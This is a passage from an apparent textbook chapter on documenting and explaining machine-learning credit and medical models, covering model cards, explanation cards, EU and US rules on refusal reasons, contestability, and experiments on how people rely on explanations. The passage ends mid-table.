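The entry "Tested on applicants from 2024, not on the self-employed" is useful because a manager can act on it by sending self-employed applicants to a loan officer, and an auditor can check whether it is true. "May contain bias" is less useful because it is true of almost any model and gives no one a reason to act differently.

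Some entries in published model cards are specific, and others are vague. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) includes one card that warns that a summary may leave out anything after the first 1,024 tokens of the input, and another that states only that the training text came from the internet and may contain all sorts of biases. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) discusses a card that describes its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model". From that description, a user can infer that the model is meant for Dutch text, but not whether it suits news, reviews or transcribed speech.

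### How completely people fill them in

Most audits use Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. Liang and colleagues examined all 74,970 models there in October 2022. Only 43% had a card, though these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Software then searched the 32,111 cards for each section:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
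| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Model cards have become more common. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 1.86 million models, 67% of which had a card. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words, and cards tended to become shorter and more standardised as developers adapted one model from another.

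The gaps have not clearly narrowed. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a tool that turns each model's public information into a machine-readable inventory. Among 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, 39% of the inventories named a training dataset, 17% described technical limitations and 10% covered safety risks. None listed an intended use, probably because of a limitation in the tool. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), an earlier audit of 378 cards, found that more than half had a section on intended use, although 31% of those sections were empty.

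Results also depend on which models the auditors pick. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) manually inspected models and found that about 74% had no information about evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% of its 100 cards included evaluation metrics, but over 80% had nothing about interpretability. A fact missing from a card may be in a paper or a datasheet, but *ES-Trace* (2026) points out that most audits look at single documents and do not trace evidence across related ones.

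Model cards most often omit the sections on limitations, evaluation, safety and environmental impact. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that current practice favours facts about a model's development over the information people need to evaluate and deploy it. For example, a lender choosing a model would usually learn how its developers trained it but not where it fails.

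Dataset cards vary widely in completeness. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 of them. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with all five recommended sections complete, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards to help an applicant who has just received a counterfactual, which model cards and datasheets don't do. The provider of the explanation runs extra tests on the model around the case in question, then states in plain language which conclusions the results support. The right content depends on the explanation method and the reader, so there is no universal template. Once the provider has written a template for one use, software can fill in the computed values.

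Their first example uses South German Credit, a dataset with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM), and a decision tree. The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the card advises her to open a savings account and build it up to 100 DM. The rest of the card covers what could upset this advice:

- The advice holds as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other credits make no difference.
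- Changes in other features, such as her job or the number of people she supports, may lead to another refusal.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same decision and the same advice.

To write this, the provider has to do four things:

1. Search for a counterfactual.
2. Follow the tree to the leaf that the counterfactual reaches. Each split on the way sets a limit on one feature, and together the limits form a box in which the tree approves everyone.
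3. Find the box around the original application in which the tree refuses everyone. Shift the approval box back by the recommended change and keep the part where the two overlap. The same advice works for everyone in this overlap.
4. Turn the limits of the boxes into sentences.

Suppose a tree approves balances above $13,000 and refuses lower ones, and the bank advises an applicant with $4,000 to add $10,000. Shifting the approval box back by $10,000 gives balances above $3,000. This overlaps the refused range between $3,000 and $13,000, so the same advice works for any applicant in that range. An applicant with $2,000 would need different advice.

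The condition about the checking account is the most valuable part of the card. Few people would guess that opening an account could get their loan application rejected, and a bank that has to print such a rule may decide to fix it. The sentence about jobs and dependants is much less useful, because an applicant who is expecting a child can't tell from it whether her application would still succeed.

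The card also omits retraining, which often invalidates counterfactuals. A lender should add the model version and say how long the advice will hold. For the applicant with high income and high debt, a card based on the four rows of the loan table could read:

> We refused your application because your recorded debt is high. You would qualify with low debt, as long as your income stays at $40,000 or more. This explanation applies to model version 1.0, which we may replace before you reapply.

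These calculations are easy for a decision tree, but people can often read a tree directly. Applicants need a card more when the model is a forest or a neural network, and finding a box with guaranteed approval is harder for those models.

### A SHAP card for a doctor

The second example explains a prediction of heart disease to a doctor. The patient's score is 0.565, and the model classifies anyone with a positive score as sick. The software finds the 50 most similar patients and reports the range of each feature among them. For each feature, it plots the patients' SHAP values, fits a curve through them, and adds the band described earlier, which shows how much predictions change when only that feature varies.

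If the software tries 20 values of each of 13 features for each of 50 patients, computing the bands takes 50 × 13 × 20 = 13,000 predictions, which is practical for a model made of small trees. The software shifts each patient's curve of predictions to pass through that patient's SHAP value, so that the band lines up with the plot.

In the published card, the band for age is narrow, so the doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how age affects the prediction. But the "similar" patients are men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol between 157 and 325 mg/dl, a group many doctors would consider too broad. A provider could choose a smaller region, which might also narrow the band, but the conclusions would then apply to fewer patients.

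### Who is responsible, and whether readers benefit

Günther and colleagues want to make the provider, rather than the reader, responsible for identifying an explanation's limits. At present, an applicant has to know that a counterfactual may fail if she gets older or changes jobs. With a card, the provider has to find this out and tell her, even if that means admitting that the explanation is of little use. They suggest that cards could also help firms meet transparency duties under the EU AI Act.

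The transfer is incomplete for SHAP. SHAP has no fixed limit on band width, so the doctor still has to judge whether a band is too wide, unless the provider sets a limit and withholds plots that exceed it.

No one has yet tested whether explanation cards improve understanding, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The closest evidence they cite is a 2024 study by Peter VanNostrand and colleagues, in which lay people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they gave a range of values instead of a single value. The study supports the loan card's use of ranges but not its longer text, and it has little bearing on the SHAP plots.

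Researchers could test this directly by giving some refused applicants a plain counterfactual and others a card, then asking both groups whether particular plans would succeed. They should include plans that the card rules out, such as opening a checking account, and check whether people read to the end.

### A checklist for attributions

An explanation card helps a reader interpret an explanation, whereas the ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* helps another analyst reproduce and judge it. Here it is for the loan applicant with high income and low debt, whose attributions were 0.225 for income and 0.125 for debt:

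| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Version 1.0, the score of 0.8 for one applicant |
| 2. Features and display | Income and debt, signed values |
| 3. Baseline | The four kinds of applicant, equally weighted |
| 4. Rule for missing features | Interventional |
| 5. Coalitions or path | All four coalitions |
| 6. Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity |
| 7. Approximation | None, exact calculation |
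| 8. Sanity check | With shuffled repayment records, both attributions average zero over many refits |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability | Losing high income lowers the score by 0.5 and losing low debt by 0.3, the same order as the attributions |
| 10. Known failure modes | Depends on the baseline; live applicants' income and debt may be correlated |

The first seven items are mostly the settings needed to compare any attributions. The last three help show whether the attribution can be trusted, and an analyst in a hurry is most likely to skip them. The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and an explanation can be poor even when its checklist is complete. In this example, a reader could still mistake 0.225 for the amount the applicant would lose if her income fell.

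### Keeping documents current

According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, developers often fail to revise documentation when they update a model, and any revisions may be too vague for users to anticipate how its behaviour will change. A new card should therefore compare the new and old versions on the same test cases. The lender could report, for example, how many applicants would get a different decision.

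The simplest safeguard is to store each card with the model version it describes and have the release software reject a model whose card has a different version number. Changes outside the model need triggers of their own:

| Event | What to update |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Model card results, attribution checklist, explanation cards |
| New data source or feature definition | Datasheet, then the model card |
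| New cut-off or override rule | System card, explanation cards |
| New kind of customer | Intended use and test results |
| Confirmed drift or a pipeline fault | Known limits, with the affected dates |
| New baseline or explanation software | Attribution checklist, explanation cards |

When a lender replaces its model, the advice on explanation cards that applicants already hold may no longer work. The lender can check the advice on each recent card against the new model and write to anyone affected.

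People can't rewrite a card every night for a system that retrains nightly. Software can fill in dates, sample sizes and test results, and trigger a human review when a result crosses a set limit. Little environmental reporting exists, but much of it is already automated, and Liang and colleagues found that model-building tools had apparently written 85% of the environmental sections.

Software can't supply facts that nobody recorded. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested model cards written by a language model and found considerably more empty sections when the language model did not have the research paper about the model being documented. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) proposes updating standard templates to match the documentation practices of the most popular models. This could keep templates up to date, but it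 could also build common omissions into them, since the documentation for even the most downloaded models often lacked a section on limitations.

### Whether documentation becomes a formality

Many cards exist mainly to fill a template. In the inventories that Erfan and colleagues generated, 99.99% had a description but only 0.22% had a meaningful one. The tool may have inserted some of the placeholder descriptions itself, but the result still shows that counting completed fields is a poor way to measure quality. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89% of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models, compared with 12% for all models. Disclaimers can protect users, though some may mainly protect the publisher.

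The evidence that detailed model cards change users' behaviour is mixed. Liang and colleagues added such cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while downloads of similar models without new cards did not change significantly. In the other batch, of 26 models, the cards had no clear effect, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. Download counts also don't measure whether anyone chose a more suitable model or avoided a harmful use.

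These audits cover a public platform where anyone can upload a model, so a lender with internal auditors may document its models better. The lender can also make model card entries harder to ignore by connecting them to its software and procedures. If the card excludes self-employed applicants, the scoring software should refuse to score their applications and send them to a loan officer. An auditor can then check that the exclusion is enforced by submitting a test application from a self-employed person and seeing whether it gets a score.

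## Giving reasons to affected people and supervisors

A lender that refuses an application usually has to tell the applicant why. How much it must say depends on where the applicant lives.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the processing's significance and expected consequences. The regulation does not define "meaningful".

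The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the assessment. The court that had to enforce that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the company needed to disclose.

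The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The Court suggested that a company could instead say how much a change in the customer's data would have changed the result.

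The lender could tell the loan applicant with high income and high debt, who scored 0.5 against a cut-off of 0.6, that the model used her income and debt, and that low debt would have raised her score to 0.8. This is a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not prescribe a method. A lender could probably also use attributions if it explained them in plain language, including the comparison they are based on.

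Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot require that trade secrets always take priority.

Two newer laws add to these rights. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment from a person at the lender, express a view and ask for a review of the decision. The directive required member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

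Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. The affected person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses but fraud detection is not, so a customer whose payment the fraud model blocks has no claim under Article 86.

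The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, those rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 depends on them, so a lender should check the current text before relying on the original date.

### What US law requires

The US duty applies whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes two purposes for this requirement,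 which are to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions and to show applicants where their credit falls short.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It has to name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. More than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score, according to a passage of the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

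However, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The loan applicant could therefore receive a letter with the single word "debt" as the reason, and she would learn much less from it than from the EU explanation above.

There is now less guidance on applying these rules to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use an algorithm too complex for them to identify those reasons. A second circular covered the sample forms lenders use for refusals. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

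The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or the official interpretation, so a lender that can't work out why its model refused someone still can't meet the requirement to give accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors want to know whether a bank has good grounds for using a model, so they look at validation, monitoring and controls as well as individual refusals. In the US, they now do this with few binding rules specific to models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduced the joint guidance of April 2026 mentioned earlier. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following this guidance. The bulletin also rescinded 1997 guidance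 on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its bank examiners. Following an executive order, the agency uses the term "super intelligence" for what laws and earlier documents call artificial intelligence, without implying that the systems are smarter than people. The framework has 16 components, such as data governance, testing and human oversight. The agency tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

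The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when it rates the risk of a use. The summary also notes that existing legal duties stay the same, although complexity and opacity can make outcomes harder to explain.

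The framework has limited relevance to the loan model because a footnote leaves models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to act on their own) mainly to the April guidance. But if the lender used a language model to write its refusal letters, the framework would be more relevant to the letters than to the model that made the decisions.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Banks must give reasons regardless of the framework, which does include a component on compliance. But the criticism has some merit, because regulators have also withdrawn the CFPB circulars and the 1997 guidance, leaving examiners and banks with less official help in deciding whether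 the reasons from a complex model are good enough.

Canada is moving towards more detailed supervision. Its banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has published Guideline E-23 on model risk, which covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline sets out what the regulator expects of institutions, so it does not give a refused applicant a right to an explanation.

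### Turning an attribution into a stated reason

Suppose a US lender has to write to the applicant who scored 0.5. It could work as follows:

1. Find out which part of the process refused her. If a bankruptcy triggered an automatic refusal, the lender has to state the bankruptcy, and the score is irrelevant. If the score was high enough but a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's review.
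2. Retrieve the logged inputs, model version and score. Here they are high income, high debt, version 1.0 and 0.5.
3. Choose a reference group. The CFPB accepts a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. In the loan model with a cut-off of 0.6, the only applicants who pass have high income and low debt.
4. Compute the attributions. Compared with an applicant who passes, she gets 0 for income and −0.3 for debt.
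5. Rank the negative attributions and keep the principal ones. Only debt is left.
6. Put the result into words and test it. The letter gives "debt" as the reason. Rescoring the application with low debt gives 0.8, which confirms that debt made the difference.

The CFPB wrote its two methods for scorecards, which give each factor points and add them up. The lender finds the factors where the applicant's points are furthest below the group's average. For a scorecard, the difference on each factor is exactly the interventional Shapley value, with the group as the baseline. The loan model has an interaction between income and debt, so it has no separate points for each. Shapley values can divide the interaction between them, but the CFPB does not say whether they qualify as a "substantially similar" method.

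### What gets lost on the way

The choice of reference group is a choice of baseline, and it can change the letter. Suppose the lender lowers its cut-off to 0.45 and refuses an applicant with low income and high debt, who scores 0.2. The applicants who barely pass now have high income and high debt. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the two accepted methods give different results:

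| Reference group | Income | Debt | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely passed | −0.30 | 0 | Income |
| All applicants | −0.175 | −0.075 | Income, debt |

The first letter is more useful to her. If she paid off her debt, her score would rise only to 0.3 and the lender would refuse her again, whereas a high income alone would get her approved. Comparing an applicant with all applicants can also leave the lender with no reason to put in the letter, because a lender that approves very few people may refuse someone who is above average on every factor.

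Real models may have several features for one topic, and grouping them can change which reason comes first. Suppose income has an attribution of −0.10, while card debt, car loans and the number of open accounts have −0.07, −0.06 and −0.05. Income ranks first if the lender lists each feature separately, but if it groups the other three as "debt", their total of −0.18 puts debt first.

Grouping can also hide a reason. If card debt contributes −0.12 and a long record of paying cards on time contributes +0.10, a combined "credit cards" entry contributes only −0.02 and may not make the top four reasons. The applicant would then not learn that her card debt was the largest obstacle.

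The result also depends on whether the lender groups features before or after computing the Shapley values. Suppose a model adds 0.3 only if three conditions all hold. Measured against someone who meets none of them, each condition gets 0.1, so grouping two of them afterward gives 0.2. If the lender merges those two into one feature first, the merged feature gets 0.15.

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter that says "rental history" can be completely accurate and still give the applicant no way to tell that rental history stands in for something else, such as membership of a disadvantaged group.

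Some attribution methods can assign importance to a factor the model never used. In the earlier example, where applicants' income and debt were perfectly correlated, the conditional method gave the two equal attributions even for the formula that ignores debt. A refusal letter based on these values would list debt as a reason, but US lenders that use a scoring system are allowed to cite only factors they scored. The interventional method gave debt an attribution of zero, so it is safer for refusal letters.

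### Recourse, contestation and justification

An applicant can respond to the letter by trying to qualify next time (recourse) or by arguing that the lender's decision was wrong and should be changed (contestation). *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes both from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Developers and lenders bear the burden of justifying the model, while an applicant who contests a decision has to find the error in her own case.

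Contestation is the harder of the two to support with explanations. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards. The applicant may be someone who would have repaid, or her true probability of repayment, given her features, may be above the lender's cut-off even though the model's estimate is below it. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so most disputes have to be about the probability.

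### Why an explanation rarely proves a mistake

People often spot a suspicious decision by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from the German Credit data in which a decision tree refused someone who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the loan amount a positive weight. Asking for more money should not make a borrower safer, so the model has clearly made a mistake.

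The mistake may not be the refusal, however. Perhaps the model was right to refuse 1,344 marks and would have been wrong to approve 1,382. The same problem appears in a small example adapted from theirs, in which x is an applicant's only feature and the cut-off is 0.5:

| x | True probability of repayment | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
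| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |

The first applicant learns that the model would have approved a nearly identical person. She is right that the model treats similar people differently, but its error is approving the other person, which gives the lender no reason to approve her.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows an error somewhere near the applicant if the common-sense rule is correct. The rule is sometimes wrong. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

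LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If its weight for a feature has the wrong sign and its linear model fits well enough, some of the black-box model's probabilities nearby must be wrong, but all the decisions there may still be right. In the same example, the black-box model's estimate falls from 1 to 0.6 as x rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while the true probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Both probabilities lead to approval throughout that range.

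They reach a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision for similar cases. An applicant may be right that one of these conditions is a bad reason for refusal, yet not be among the people it harmed.

Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so evidence of a nearby error gives a lender little reason to reverse a particular decision. This applies even to models that are better than the tree in the German Credit example. That tree was deliberately left to grow without limits, and its accuracy was 68%, whereas approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time.

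### Three stronger grounds for a challenge

Equally good models may disagree about the applicant, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For example, the loan model and the version without an interaction disagree about our applicant if the cut-off is 0.52, so one of them must be wrong about her.

Suppose a lender trains its model 100 times with different random seeds and other reasonable choices, and 70 of the resulting models refuse a loan applicant while 30 approve her. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70% are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure, and to pick the models at random so that nobody can choose ones that support a preferred answer.

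The level of disagreement between models does not show which decision is correct, and most of the models in this example still produce a refusal. Disagreement will also be high for many people who score close to the cut-off, however good the model is. Low disagreement does not prove that a decision is correct, because models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake. Disagreement is therefore a better reason to send a case to a loan officer than to approve it automatically.

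Wrong input data are a more decisive ground for challenging a refusal. Suppose the lender recorded our applicant's debt as high because it confused her with someone of the same name. Correcting the record raises her score from 0.5 to 0.8, above the 0.6 cut-off. The lender then can't reasonably keep the refusal unless it doubts its own model. A correction that left her score below the cut-off would not be enough to overturn the refusal.

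Applicants can use this ground only if they can see the values the lender recorded. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend "what-if access", which lets applicants submit a limited number of altered inputs and see the model's output.

The remaining ground for contesting a decision is evidence that the model did not consider. Our applicant could show that an inheritance will clear her debt next month. The refusal may have been correct based on her income and debt alone, but may be wrong once the lender knows about the inheritance. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender has the best possible model both with and without that evidence.

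Lenders do not have such models for every document an applicant might send, so in practice the two sides have to negotiate. Applicants also tend to send only evidence that helps them, and the loan officer has to allow for this. This ground is strongest when the model is inaccurate or very uncertain about the person.

All three grounds measure the lender against its own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to those aims, such as an argument that an accurate prediction is still discriminatory.

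### The case for counterfactuals

Sandra Wachter and her co-authors argued in 2017 that counterfactuals help people contest decisions by showing which factors mattered. Huang and Grote add that counterfactuals take little computation, can be produced without inspecting the model's internals, and use a kind of reasoning that people develop in childhood.

A counterfactual can help someone discover an error in their record. If a lender tells an applicant with low debt that it would have approved her had her debt been low, she knows that its record is wrong and that the error changed the result. This is an exception to the claim that explanations reveal only nearby errors, although her own documents, not the counterfactual, prove the error.

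But the counterfactual may not mention the feature that is wrong. Suppose the applicant who needed either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job has really worked there for four years, but the lender recorded three. If the lender tells her only to earn $8,000 more, she has no reason to question her employment record, and may spend years trying to raise her income when she should already have qualified. A list of the recorded inputs would have shown her the error.

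Huang and Grote similarly conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting applicants test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, much like what-if access. The applicant above could enter four years and see that the model approves her. Although the two papers start from different positions, both find a single counterfactual chosen by the lender inadequate, and both would let applicants test the model themselves.

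It is less clear whether people have a legal right to do this. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them the right to contest certain fully automated decisions, to express their point of view and to have a person intervene. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this right may include access to what-if queries and to figures on how much equally good models disagree. The judgment in C-203/22 offers some support, because the Court treated the right to an explanation as a way to make the right to contest effective. But the Court did not require lenders to open their models to queries or train additional ones.

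These measures also have drawbacks. Queries could expose how a proprietary model works, every additional model has to meet the lender's fairness standards, and staff have to read whatever evidence applicants send. Showing applicants their recorded inputs is much easier. For our applicant, the lender would only need to add this to its letter: "We recorded your income as $40,000 or more and your debt as high. Please tell us if either is wrong."

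## How people use and misread explanations

A loan officer given a correct attribution with a suitable baseline can still make worse decisions, because the officer may misread it or trust it too much. Only experiments with people can show whether this happens. These experiments measure what Sun calls utility, which is whether an explanation helps its reader achieve a goal.

### What a good experiment measures

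Researchers mostly set readers one of three tasks:

| Task | Ability it tests | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | Knowing how the model behaves | What would this applicant score with low debt? |
| Spot the model's errors | Telling good advice from bad | Is this score low because a branch entered monthly income? |
| Make the decision with the model's help | Doing better than the person or the model alone | Should the lender approve this loan? |

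Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a reader who can predict a model's outputs perfectly will also predict its mistakes, but may not notice that they are mistakes.

Accuracy on the decision task can also mislead. Overreliance means following advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. For a yes/no decision,

accuracy = p × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

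where p is the share of cases in which the model is right. Suppose p is 75%. An officer who accepts everything is right 75% of the time and catches no errors. An officer who accepts 80% of the right advice and rejects half of the wrong advice is right only 72.5% of the time, although this officer can partly tell the two apart.

To beat this model, which is right 75% of the time, an officer has to reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice. If the model is right 90% of the time, the officer has to reject wrong advice more than nine times as often. Accurate models are therefore hard to improve on. An experiment should report the share of wrong advice and the share of right advice that people reject, as well as their overall accuracy.

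### Why ratings are a poor substitute

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Asking readers whether they trust a model or find its explanation satisfying is easier than observing whether they rely on it, but it doesn't measure reliance. People may trust a system simply because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative.

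Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI system. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the justification for answers without an explanation at 2.6 when the answer was right and 2.8 when it was wrong. With an explanation, both ratings rose to 5.5. Participants liked having an explanation, but their ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

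Choosing the explanation that users rate highest can mean rejecting one that improves their decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan applications with different kinds of help. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable, but counterfactuals improved their accuracy, while feature attributions did not.

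### Early experiments

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset about incomes, a trained model and an explanation tool. Five used SHAP, and six used a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at that age.

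Only four of the 11 found this fault. Three noticed that two features both recorded education, and one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but they could have worked that out without either tool.

A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists suggested that these problems were common. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, even with a tutorial. Participants leaned towards deploying models they had found suspicious, and some did so even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations. More experienced participants did this less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 data scientists, similarly found that curiosity drove novices' use of such tools, while experts were more cautious.

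Readable models have problems too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its formula. Every version gave the same prediction for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

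People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate. In the first experiment they also said they were more confident in the model, so their stated confidence did not match their behaviour.

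The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the formula could read this number, yet they corrected the prediction less than those who saw only a black box. The probable reason is information overload. When a later experiment added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared.

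Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people and models do better together than either alone. Earlier studies had found benefits only when the model was more accurate than both the person and the team, so people could have improved just by following its advice more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore used models about as accurate as their participants. On three datasets, people did better with the model's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether or not it was correct.

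### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used one with 796 people, who had to say which of two models would predict Airbnb prices better. Each person saw bar charts of feature attributions, which for some participants were random numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

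| Source of the bar charts | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |

People shown SHAP explanations chose correctly 69.5% of the time. That is only about nine percentage points better than people shown random numbers as a placebo, and almost 20 points better than the 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random charts picked the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples with 27 features. With 19 features, SHAP's advantage over the placebo was about three points, which could easily be due to chance. Ridge regression, a simple linear model that many people consider readable, did much worse than the placebo with 27 features.

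### Clinicians and biased models

Expertise does not always protect readers from misreading explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Predictions from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if they also saw heatmaps of the areas the model relied on.

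The researchers also built models with deliberate biases, such as letting a patient's age distort the result. Heatmaps could in principle have exposed these biases, but they did not significantly reduce the harm. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them.

### Does a more faithful explanation help its reader?

The faithfulness tests described earlier rest on the assumption that readers understand more when an explanation matches the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Participants saw jagged curves, each hiding a peak or a valley, and predicted how a simulated AI would classify them. A heatmap was meant to highlight the part of each curve that determined the answer, but the researchers shifted the highlighting by different amounts for different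 groups. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then was tested on 20 more.

| Share of the highlighted area in the right place | Average test accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
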